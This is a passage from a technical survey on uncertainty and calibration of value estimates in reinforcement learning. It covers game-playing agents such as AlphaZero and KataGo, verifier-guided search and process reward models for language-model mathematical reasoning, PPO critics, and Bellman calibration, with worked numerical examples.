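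The method did not make an agent stronger at Tak, a two-player strategy board game, when Vadocz (2024) tested it in *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by two of the method's developers. Vadocz planned to measure unfamiliarity by random network distillation, one of the methods Diaz-Bone and colleagues had compared with theirs. After long tuning, its scores for seen and unseen positions still fell at about the same rate during training, and they depended more on the number of pieces on the board than on whether the position had been seen. Vadocz replaced it with two kinds of record of past positions, one that recognised only exact repeats and one that also treated similar positions as familiar.

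Both made the agent visit more distinct positions, but neither raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength calculated from match results. With the exact record and a large β, exploration may have lowered the rating. Each version had only one to three runs, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

Vadocz found one clear reason why the exact record failed. After a few moves of Tak, almost every position is new, so every direction gets the same bonus and the bonus no longer guides the search. The record that grouped similar positions avoided this problem but did not affect strength either. Such a bonus may be less useful in self-play. In DeepSea an agent can train for a long time without ever finding the reward, whereas an agent that plays against a copy of itself regularly wins. The opponent can also punish an exploratory move.

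### Practising from unstable positions

A program can also use reliability scores to choose what to learn from. AlphaZero trains its value network on the final result of each game, so every position in a game gets that result as its label, however much luck was involved. In *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2025) replay parts of games from positions where this label is unstable.

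Their score is the label change rate, which describes how often independent plays from the same position end in different results. If a player wins from a position with probability p, and there are no draws, two independent plays differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 for an even position and 0.18 for one that the player wins 90 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues start with a prior estimate of the rate and update it with the changes they observe. The estimate typically differed from measured rates by 0.02.

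During self-play, the program branches from positions with a high rate and plays a runner-up, a move that the search considered but did not choose. Cheng and colleagues found that when a deeper search changed the best move, the new best move was among the top three runners-up 79 per cent of the time. The program combines the results of the branches into a less noisy value label. Four independent plays, for example, would halve the label's standard deviation. But branches that start with different moves are not exact repeats, and a weak runner-up could pull the label below the position's true value.

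Ten variations per game worked best. Sample efficiency (the strength an agent gains from a given amount of play) improved by up to 58.5 per cent early in training on 9×9 Go and by up to 47.3 per cent late in training on the full 19×19 board. Unlike Vadocz's novelty bonus, this method improved learning in a board game.

The label change rate mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty. A perfectly balanced position would keep a rate of 0.5 even if the network valued it correctly. This would be a defect in an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but the averaging is meant to correct noisy results. Some of the gain may also come from training from positions other than the usual starting one. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit, which restarts games from past positions without scoring them, already learned faster than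 AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The 2026 method adds a network that learns which positions are worth revisiting because the agent made mistakes there.

An AlphaZero-style agent can also request an expert's demonstration during self-play, as in *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations* (Rajamäe, 2026). Rajamäe measures uncertainty by the variance of the values that the search passes back for the chosen move. This variance would stay low if the network misjudged all the leaves in the same way.

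### Choosing the final move by a lower bound

Visit counts respond slowly when a search discovers a better move late, because the old favourite has a large lead. The move with the highest average is a risky alternative, since that average might come from a few lucky leaves. A compromise is to play the move with the highest lower confidence bound. A simple version subtracts two standard errors:

lower bound = average − 2s/√n

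where s is the standard deviation of the move's leaf values and n is its number of visits. Suppose s is 0.3 for three moves, with values expressed as win rates from 0 to 1:

| Move | Visits | Average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| B | 60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| C | 4 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

AlphaZero's rule selects A, choosing by the highest average selects C, and choosing by the highest lower bound selects B. The lower-bound rule is the same as the pessimistic choice among slot machines, with simulations in place of recorded plays.

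The bound treats the leaves as independent evidence, an assumption Oren and colleagues took care to avoid. After 25,600 visits, two standard errors are less than 0.004, so the bound is almost equal to the average and is just as wrong if the network misjudges the whole line of play.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested KataGo on Go endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can find every winning move. On 22 difficult problems, KataGo's strong network found a correct move 58.2 per cent of the time without search and 73.6 per cent with 100 visits. On a larger and easier set, built from perfectly played endgames, it was right 98.3 per cent of the time with search. But small errors add up over a game. In matches against the solver from these easier positions, with 500 visits per move, KataGo turned its winning position into a win in 90.8 per cent of games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026),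 in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, use Connect Four, a solved game, to study the same gap between strong and perfect play.

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but with more search that move's value dropped and KataGo switched to a losing one. The lower bounds of the losing moves stayed high, although their true win rate against perfect play is 0. In another problem, almost all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move, while the estimated win rate of the only winning move stayed below 0.4.

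These cases show that a lower bound cannot correct an error that the network makes throughout a line of play. They do not show how often a lower bound fails, because Husna and Müller picked them for their interesting mistakes. Dynamic stopping would not correct such an error either. In the first problem, a long search would label the losing move as correct, so the stopping network would learn to keep searching until KataGo had switched from the winning move to the losing one.

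A score that the network learns separately might do better, because it does not depend on disagreement among the leaves. KataGo's *Releases* page lists two such outputs, which estimate the network's uncertainty about a position. Husna and Müller's puzzles would test these outputs well, because the solver can identify exactly which of KataGo's evaluations are wrong.

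## Uncertain value models in language-model search

A language model can write the solution to a mathematics problem step by step. A program can search among the possible steps, much as AlphaZero searches among moves, using a learned score for each unfinished solution as a guide. If the score is wrong, the search may discard the only solution that would have worked.

### Scoring an unfinished solution

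*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares two kinds of scoring model, or verifier. An outcome value model estimates the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from the text so far. Yu, Li and Wang trained it on 50 or 100 solutions that the language model wrote for each problem, labelling each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if not. A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether each step is correct and is trained on labels for individual steps.

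The outcome value model's score is an action value in the strict sense. If a correct answer earns 1 and there is no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success. Adding a given step to a text always produces the same longer text, so the step's value is the longer text's value.

A PRM's score corresponds only loosely to an action value. A step that restates the problem is correct but brings the answer no closer, and a solution that contains an error can still reach the right answer. Many programs treat PRM scores as success probabilities anyway. Unlike a Q-learning critic, both verifiers learn from labels that come from finished solutions or marked steps, so errors don't spread backwards through bootstrapped targets.

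In the beam search that Yu and colleagues use, the program keeps b unfinished solutions. The language model writes eight possible next steps for each, and the verifier scores all the results. The program keeps the b highest-scoring results and permanently discards the rest. With b = 8, it picks 8 out of 64 candidates at every step.

### Why guided search falls behind

An alternative to verifier-guided search is repeated sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently, without a verifier. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. They tested two 7-billion-parameter language models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty.

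On GSM8K, search guided by a PRM led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at only four solutions. The table gives the lead of guided search on MATH for one of the language models, in percentage points. The last column is for models trained only on Levels 1 to 4.

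| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The losses tend to be largest on hard problems, where search should be most useful. The comparison also favors guided search, which generates far more text per finished solution because it produces eight candidates for every one it keeps. Poor training data may have hurt the PRM's results, since Yu and colleagues found that its public training data was noisy and lacked some labels.

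Repeated sampling improves steadily with more attempts because they fail independently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, 32 attempts have a 97 per cent chance of including a correct one. In guided search, one bad ranking near the start can remove every promising candidate, and all 32 finished solutions then contain the same mistake. Generating more candidates also gives the verifier more chances to overrate a wrong one. The same selection for overestimates inflates the maximum in Q-learning.

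To find out where searches went wrong, Yu and colleagues had the language model complete each candidate several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches with the outcome value model, there was a step at which valid candidates were available but the value model ranked them all too low to be kept. These percentages are approximate because the completions can miss a valid candidate. If each completion has a 5 per cent chance of success, the 16 completions used on MATH would all fail 44 per cent of the time.

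Yu and colleagues then tried relying less on the verifier by picking candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T). At T = 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. This almost random choice kept a valid candidate more often than the verifier's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on Level 5 problems outside the training data. They measured this at single selection steps and didn't run whole searches with the random rule, but the result is still strong evidence against the ranking.

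### Keeping a doubtful candidate

An almost random choice ignores whatever the verifier has learned. A better rule would depart from the ranking only where the scores are doubtful. Suppose a search has four unfinished solutions and room for two. Only C leads to the correct answer, and its approach is unlike anything in the verifier's training data:

| Candidate | Score | Standard deviation of the score | Leads to the answer |
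|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.01 | no |
| B | 0.75 | 0.01 | no |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | yes |
| D | 0.40 | 0.01 | no |

Keeping the top-scored half leaves A and B, and the search fails. Thompson sampling instead draws a score for each candidate from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation shown, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. C wins about 25 per cent of the draws and A wins nearly all the rest, because A is reliably a little better than B. If the program repeats the draw until two different candidates have won, it almost always keeps A and C.

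The rescue depends on the standard deviation being large where the score is wrong. If C's standard deviation were 0.05, C would win about one draw in 20,000, and B would usually take the second place.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) blame the scaling flaws of value-guided search on value models that become unreliable on unfamiliar reasoning. Their method adds an uncertainty term to the value model's output, so that each candidate has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. The selection rule, Group Thompson Sampling, draws from these ranges to choose which candidates to keep. On GSM8K with 16 solutions, coverage was 90.5 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for ordinary value-guided search, so about a third fewer problems went unsolved.

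The results depended heavily on how the search used the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues also tried an optimistic bonus for uncertainty, which did worse than ignoring uncertainty. A likely reason is that a fixed bonus can fill every place with candidates whose scores are low but very uncertain. If the example had two more candidates, each with a score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.40, a bonus of one standard deviation would raise both to 0.95. They would take both places, ahead of C at 0.90 and A at 0.81. Under Thompson sampling, A would still win about 40 per cent of the draws.

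Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method failed on MATH. This is a serious limitation because the scaling flaws are much worse on MATH than on GSM8K.

### Re-estimating the chance of success

A score can rank candidates perfectly without being an accurate probability. If every score were twice the true chance of success, beam search would make the same choices as it would with the true probabilities, but a program that used the scores to decide how long to keep trying would stop too early. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studies the use of scores to decide how long to keep trying.

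The true chance of success is unusually easy to estimate in language-model search, because a program can restart the model from the same half-written text any number of times, whereas a robot can rarely return to exactly the same state. Park and colleagues took 500 questions from the MATH training set and had a language model write several solutions to each. From every intermediate step they generated further completions and counted how many were correct. If 3 of 8 were correct, the estimate for that step would be 0.375.

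They compared these estimates with the scores of a leading open PRM, using six language models. On MATH500, a test set of 500 MATH problems, the PRM's expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, after grouping similar scores) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. The error was largest for a model that solves 14 per cent of the AIME problems in one attempt, and overestimates made up 97 per cent of the squared error for that model.

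One problem is that a PRM receives only the text of a partial solution, with no information about which language model will finish it. A strong model might be almost certain to complete a half-written proof that a weak one has no hope of completing. Park and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the PRM separately on each language model's success rates.

They also changed what it predicts. In place of one score, the new version outputs several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10, 50 and 90 per cent levels. For quantile level β, prediction r and measured success rate p, the training loss is

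β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss for predicting too high is nine times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount. The loss is smallest when the success rate falls below the prediction in 10 per cent of cases, so the output serves as a cautious lower estimate.

After this training, the gap on the AIME problems fell to between 0.004 and 0.10, although all the training questions came from MATH. Standard corrections that stretch or shift every score in the same way did less well on AIME. The smallest gap was for a model that solves 0.4 per cent of AIME problems, so a score near zero for everything would do about as well. On MATH500 the improvements were smaller, and one of the four error measures became slightly worse for two of the six models.

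*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies another weakness of the method. Because the method predicts each quantile separately, the quantiles can cross, putting the 10 per cent level above the 50 per cent level, which is impossible for a real distribution. The paper proposes learning the whole distribution instead.

### Deciding how many attempts to make

With a success probability p per attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one correct solution with probability C, a program therefore needs

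n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 2 attempts if p = 0.9, 7 if p = 0.5 and 44 if p = 0.1. Park and colleagues put the 10 per cent quantile in place of p and allow at most 64 attempts. The original PRM then chooses the final answer from the attempts.

Since the 10 per cent quantile is meant to be too high in one case in ten, the guarantee for these settings is at best 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 per cent. It also assumes unlimited attempts, and it applies to the chosen answer only if the scorer can always recognise a correct solution.

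The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers on MATH500 for four of the language models. The last column is the average number of attempts with calibrated scores, as a share of 64.

| Model | One attempt | 64 attempts | Original scores set the number | Calibrated scores set the number | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
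| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

With the original scores, the program made a single attempt at nearly every question, which requires a score of at least 0.99, and it did almost the same on the AIME problems. This test is partly unfair to the PRM, which was trained to spot wrong steps but has to give a score before the language model has written any. The calibrated version learned to judge the difficulty of the question, and with its scores the program made about four times as many attempts on Level 5 questions as on Level 1.

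On the AIME problems, the calibrated scores led the models to use 91 to 100 per cent of the attempts. This saved very little, but it is right for questions the models usually fail. Park and colleagues point out that a program could also use such a low score as a reason to give up or to pass the question to a stronger model. The test had only 60 problems, so its accuracy figures are too noisy to support firm conclusions. One model's accuracy fell from 26.7 to 18.0 per cent with 96 per cent of the attempts, and another's rose from 11.7 to 18.9 per cent with 91 per cent.

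Calibrated scores can also set the width of a beam search. On MATH500, one model's accuracy rose from 70.2 per cent with full-width beam search to 85.4 per cent when the search generated only 40 per cent as much. Fewer candidates should not raise accuracy if the verifier ranks them well, so this looks like another example of the scaling flaws, in which a narrower search gives the PRM fewer chances to select a wrong candidate.

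### Uncertainty estimates under search

A model that predicts the verifier's errors can itself be wrong, and search tends to reach the cases where it is wrong. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports an attempt that failed for this reason. A second network, the process uncertainty model, learned to predict where a PRM's scores were unreliable, and the search tried more continuations at those points. The second network did well on held-out data similar to its training data, but in search it did not improve on ordinary beam search for instruction-tuned models. For models trained to reason at length, it lowered performance, and more so as computation increased.

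The proposed explanation is that search exposes both networks to unfamiliar texts. Search keeps the candidates that the PRM scores highly, including strange ones that it overrates. The uncertainty model was also trained on few such texts, so even thorough testing on ordinary solutions is weak evidence of how it will behave on the ones that search selects.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different estimate. The method randomly switches off parts of the PRM, scores the same text several times and uses the variation in the scores as the uncertainty. A learned controller allocates computation. Random switching needs no second network trained on past errors, so it may depend less on the text being familiar, but it cannot detect a mistake that every version of the PRM makes.

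Researchers also disagree about whether guided search is worth the extra computation. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi found that guided search gave no statistically significant improvement over writing complete solutions and choosing the best. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues observed that AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on GSM8K and on an arithmetic puzzle as its search budget grew. They addressed this by changing how the search picks candidates.

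Better verifiers may help more. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to guide a search that did better than majority voting or picking the best complete solution. Yu and colleagues had not tested larger verifiers or training sets, so the scaling flaws they found may partly reflect weak verifiers. The two results are hard to compare directly because coverage counts a problem as solved if any solution is correct, while voting produces a single answer.

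### Critics that only help with training

Language models also learn from rewards, but the critic has a narrower role in their training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, makes the steps of an answer more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted and less likely if it was worse. If the critic gave an unfinished answer a 70 per cent chance of being correct and it turned out to be correct, the difference is +0.3. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing methods of this kind use the critic only to reduce the noise in these comparisons. The critic never chooses words, since a model may have 150,000 word fragments to choose from at each point, too many for the usual methods of selecting actions by value.

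Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each result with the group's average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, in more than 1,200 runs, including 96 with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches of data. With large batches, GRPO often overtook versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping, though it needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer and more complex.

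In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between two small critics to improve PPO. An ordinary ensemble did not work because critics for language models usually start as copies of the same trained model, unlike the critics that An and colleagues used for robots, which start from different random parameters. When the copies also learn from the same data, their predictions are almost identical. Liu and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question between the two critics, so that both see every question but never the same answer.

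The value is the average of the two critics' estimates, and their standard deviation changes the training in two ways. Liu and colleagues skip the language model's update where the critics agree most, because they take agreement as a sign that little is left to learn. They also remove the usual bonus for varied output where the critics disagree most, on the grounds that variety there is often irrelevant to the reasoning. This second rule is the opposite of the exploration bonuses used in games and mazes.

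Skipping the 20 per cent of states with the closest agreement raised accuracy by about 6 points when each batch of data was reused four times. Overall, the method beat ordinary PPO by more than 6 per cent with a model of 4 billion parameters and by about 3 per cent with models of 8 and 14 billion. It also cut peak memory use by a fifth.

These results measure the language model's performance and do not establish that the critics disagree more when their errors are larger. Some of the disagreement must come from chance. Suppose each critic learns from its own four answers to a question. The success rates in their data will typically differ by 0.35 if the language model answers correctly half the time, and by 0.15 if it is right 95 per cent of the time. The critics will therefore tend to disagree more about questions the model answers inconsistently, even when both have learned all they can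 from their data. This may be an advantage for choosing which states to learn from, since the model can learn little from a question it always gets right.

A single critic can predict returns poorly. *T1* (2026), on training models to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, tracks explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that gives every state the same value scores 0. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic scored −39, meaning the variance of its errors was 40 times that of the returns. Doubling the critic's learning rate relative to the language model's raised the score to 0.11, but the critic was still far from reliable.

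A critic can also be roughly right about an answer as a whole but miss the step that ruined it. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimates the value of intermediate states by repeated completion, as Park and colleagues did, and finds that the true values change sharply from one state to another while the critic's predictions change comparatively little. Training the critic on only three well-separated states per answer reduced this mismatch and improved the language model.

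*EasyPPO* (2026) traces part of the instability to questions with very noisy results, which can dominate the critic's training. To correct this, it divides each question's loss by the standard deviation of its returns. The variance of the return is the right measure here because the aim is to balance noise in the training data, not to assess how reliable the critic's estimates are. Together with two other changes, this improved the best scores over ordinary PPO by 14.9 per cent in coding, 2.3 per cent in mathematics and 9.5 per cent in search tasks.

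Most systems discard the critic after training. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) keeps it and uses its output as a confidence score for numerical predictions, such as the nutritional content of a meal. As training progressed, the scores tracked the quality of the predictions on validation data more closely, even when the reward was only pass or fail.

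## Whether the scores can be trusted: calibration and its failures

A score can rise and fall with the quality of a critic's predictions and still have the wrong size, which matters to any agent that subtracts the score from a value or uses it to decide when to stop. The first check is whether the values are right on average, and the second is whether the estimated errors match the real ones. A critic whose values are all 3 too high fails the first check but passes the second if its estimated error is always 3. A critic that is right on average but has errors of plus or minus 10 fails the second check if its estimated error is always 1.

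### Testing values and testing scores

To check a critic's values, a tester can take the states it values at about 10, run the policy from each, and average the returns. If the average is 7, values near 10 are about 3 too high. *RE-SAC* (2026), on the control of a bus fleet, measures the critic's signed error as well as the agent's return, because a less pessimistic training target improves the values only if they were too low.

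To check the scores, the tester groups predictions by stated error instead of by value. The measure in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) takes the gap between the root mean square stated error and the root mean square actual error in each group, divides it by the stated error, and averages over the groups. The result is 0 if the two errors match in every group. If groups with stated errors of 1, 2 and 4 have actual errors of 1.5, 2 and 3, the result is (0.5 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.25.

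A scorer that can't tell accurate values from inaccurate ones can also get a calibration error of 0. Suppose half the values have a typical error of 1 and the other half 3. The root mean square error over all of them is √5, or about 2.24. If the scorer states √5 for every value, all the values fall into one group, where the stated and actual errors match exactly. The tester therefore also has to check that the scores vary and that larger scores go with larger errors.

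Observed returns include luck, which inflates the apparent error, as in the lottery. Two independent returns, G₁ and G₂, from the same state and action solve this problem. If Q̂ is the estimate and Q the true value,

average of (G₁ − Q̂)(G₂ − Q̂) = (Q − Q̂)²

because the luck in one return is unrelated to the luck in the other. Single products vary widely and can be negative, so only averages over a group are useful. The agent also has to return to the same state, which is practical mainly in a simulator or, as with the calibrated process reward models, in a half-written text.

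This test takes many steps when the horizon is long. Suppose each reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 0.99. The return then has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), about 50, and a standard deviation of about 7.1. Measuring the value of one state with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 200 returns, and each has to run for about 460 steps before the discount weight falls below 1 per cent, which makes more than 90,000 steps in total. Using returns from successive states of the same episode takes fewer steps, but these returns share most of their rewards and so add little independent evidence.

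Calibration is also harder to test when the policy keeps changing, because each return reflects the policy that produced it. The tester has to freeze the policy and the critic and then collect new returns, but the results describe a critic that further training soon replaces. In offline reinforcement learning, the tester cannot collect returns from the new policy at all.

One-step errors are easier to observe, but a score can match them and still miss the error in the value. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that in DeepSea, a grid with a single distant reward, an ensemble's disagreement behaved much like an inverse visit count, which is a reasonable guide to the local TD error. But every episode starts in the same corner, so the count rises fastest there, even though the corner's value stays uncertain until the agent has explored the rest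 of the grid.

### Bellman calibration

To check values without long returns, van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare each prediction with the average one-step target. A value function v is Bellman calibrated if

v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

The average on the right covers all states with the same predicted value, with actions chosen by the policy under evaluation. If the states valued at 10 have targets that average 8, the critic is miscalibrated at 10. The true value function is always calibrated, because its value equals the average target in every state. Calibration requires this equality only on average over states with the same prediction. That condition is much weaker but much easier to test, because the tester only has to estimate a curve of average target against predicted value, however many variables describe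 a state.

A critic can pass a calibration test and still be useless for making choices. Suppose two equally common states end the episode, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 10, and the critic values both at 5. The critic is perfectly calibrated because the targets average 5, but its values give an agent no reason to prefer the better state. Remapping the critic's output from 5 to another number would not help, because both states would still get the same value.

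Van der Laan and Kallus separate this kind of error from miscalibration in what they call a calibration-refinement bound:

value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The errors are root mean squares over states. The refinement error is the error left after the best possible relabelling of the predictions. C is 1 if following the policy leaves the distribution of states unchanged, and it grows if the policy drifts to states that are rare in the data. In the two-state example, the calibration error is 0 and the refinement error of 5 accounts for the whole error in the values. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so the bound is usually too loose to estimate the error. It is more useful for distinguishing errors that recalibration can remove from those it can't.

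The critic in the three-state chain estimates every state at twice its true value. Only C's estimate differs from its one-step target, so the calibration error is √(100/3), about 5.8, while the estimates are off by about 9.1 from the true values. The refinement error is zero because recalibration can correct all three estimates by relabelling them.

Iterated Bellman calibration, the procedure that van der Laan and Kallus propose, looks for such a relabelling. It leaves the critic alone and learns a map g from old predictions to new ones:

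1. Start with g(v) = v.
2. For each transition in a separate calibration sample, compute the target r + γg(v(s′)).
3. Group the transitions by the critic's original prediction for s, and set g for each group to the average target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until g stops changing.

With each state in its own group, the chain needs three rounds:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.2 | 18 | 20 |
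| 1 | 16.2 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

If all three states shared a group, g would settle at 8.33 for each and lose the differences between them. Narrower groups preserve more information but average over fewer transitions. In theory, the number of groups should grow with the cube root of the sample size. The calibration error then shrinks at about the same rate, so halving it takes roughly eight times as much data. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, to choose the groups once, and then keeping them fixed.

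Data from a different policy require a correction. Van der Laan and Kallus combine a model of the average target with weights that show how much likelier the new policy is to take each recorded action than the policy that collected the data. The corrected target is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. Where the new policy's actions are rare in the data, the weights can become very large and the targets noisy. Their follow-up, *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applies the same kind of recalibration to a related set of weights, which describe how much more often each state and action occurs under the new policy than in the data.

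They first tested the recalibration of values on simulated problems, with 100 repetitions of each. The table gives the errors after calibration as a share of the errors before it:

| Source of the error | Calibration map | Squared value error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic too simple, scale and offset wrong | linear | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Training stopped after four rounds | linear | 0.78 | 0.70 |
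| Rewards changed after training | linear, recent data | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Critic too simple, nonlinear distortion | isotonic | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Van der Laan and Kallus designed these problems so that the critic's values were informative but on the wrong scale, the kind of error the method can correct. Even so, in the last row the calibration error nearly halves while the value error falls by only 8 per cent.

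A test on recorded data from the hopper robot, covering eleven policies and 20 random splits of the data, shows the limits more clearly. The recommended method reduced the calibration error of a reasonably well-trained critic by 21 per cent, but the squared one-step error of its Q-values hardly changed, and the error in the estimated policy returns fell by only 2 per cent. Linear and purely isotonic maps could make the calibration worse.

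Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map may not change the agent's behaviour, because the map preserves the order of the Q-values. The new scale matters when the agent compares a Q-value with something else, such as a fixed threshold or a penalty in units of reward.

### How selection exposes errors in the score

Agents act on the action with the highest adjusted value, and an error in a score can determine which action that is. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The agent subtracts a score from each estimate and picks the action with the higher result. For any two numbers,

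max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. If both actions have a score of 1, both adjusted values average −1 and their difference averages 0. The size of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.16 averages 3.16 × √(2/π) ≈ 2.52, so the adjusted value of the chosen action averages

−1 + 2.52/2 ≈ +0.26

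With the correct scores of 1 and 3, the adjusted values average −1 and −3, and their difference averages 2. The average size of a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is

s√(2/π) exp(−m²/2s²) + m(2Φ(m/s) − 1)

With m = 2 and s = 3.16, this is 2.066 + 0.946 = 3.012. The adjusted value of the chosen action therefore averages

−2 + 3.012/2 ≈ −0.49

Even with the penalty, one score that is too low is enough to make the agent expect more than either action is worth. With equal scores, the agent picks the noisier action half the time, and in those cases the adjusted value averages +1.27. With correct scores, it picks that action 26 per cent of the time. Giving both actions the uniform score of 2.24 would lower the average to −0.97, but the agent would still pick the noisier action half the time.

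Even correct scores understate the errors of some chosen actions. The agent chooses the noisier action, despite its larger penalty, only when its estimated value is high, usually because of an overestimate. In those cases, the action's adjusted value averages +0.53 and its typical error is about 3.9 instead of 3. Testing a score on all actions can therefore miss its failure on the actions the agent takes.

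This is a case of the optimizer's curse, the bias that also inflates the maximum in Q-learning. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) analyses it for data-based decisions in general. The effect can be stronger in reinforcement learning because training repeatedly moves the policy towards actions with high predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can find and exploit a model's blind spots in this way.

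### Scores that go stale

A score learned from past errors reflects an earlier version of the critic. Suppose the critic's error halves every 10,000 updates, and the score is a running average of the error that looks back about 5,000 updates. The score will then be about 1.5 times the current error, which makes a pessimistic agent somewhat too cautious. If the environment changes and the error jumps from 1 to 10, the score reaches only 2.6 after 1,000 updates, so the agent trusts its values too much when they have just become unreliable.

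Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether uncertainty falls as an agent learns. They added four kinds of uncertainty estimate to DQN on three small control tasks, with five runs each. Only the estimate from an "evidential" network, which measures how densely the training data cover the area around a state, fell during training. The estimates from an ensemble, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) and deep kernel learning (based on similarity to learned reference points) rose or failed to settle, so their level was a poor guide to how much the agent had learned.

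Periodic recalibration on recent data can help. In van der Laan and Kallus's test with changed rewards, a linear map fitted to only 100 recent samples reduced the squared value error of a critic trained on 2,000 old ones by 37 per cent. The test concerned values, not reliability scores, but the same approach could rescale a score. It was also an easy case because the new rewards were 1.5 times the old ones plus 2, so a linear map could express the change in the true values exactly. If the goal had moved, the states would have needed a new ranking, which a linear map with a positive slope can't provide.

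Recalibration uses up data that the critic could otherwise learn from, and small samples give rough corrections. If 100 recent errors are split into ten equal groups, the estimate of each group's typical error is uncertain by about 22 per cent, assuming normal errors. DEUP gives the scorer inputs that describe what the critic has learned. This reduces the need for recalibration, but only if those inputs capture how the critic has changed.

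### A scorer that shares the critic's blind spots

Many scorers use the critic's internal features, which saves computation but makes some errors undetectable. If the critic represents a level crossing and a quiet street by the same features, a scorer that receives only those features must give both the same score. Training the scorer further would not help, because its input lacks the information that distinguishes them.

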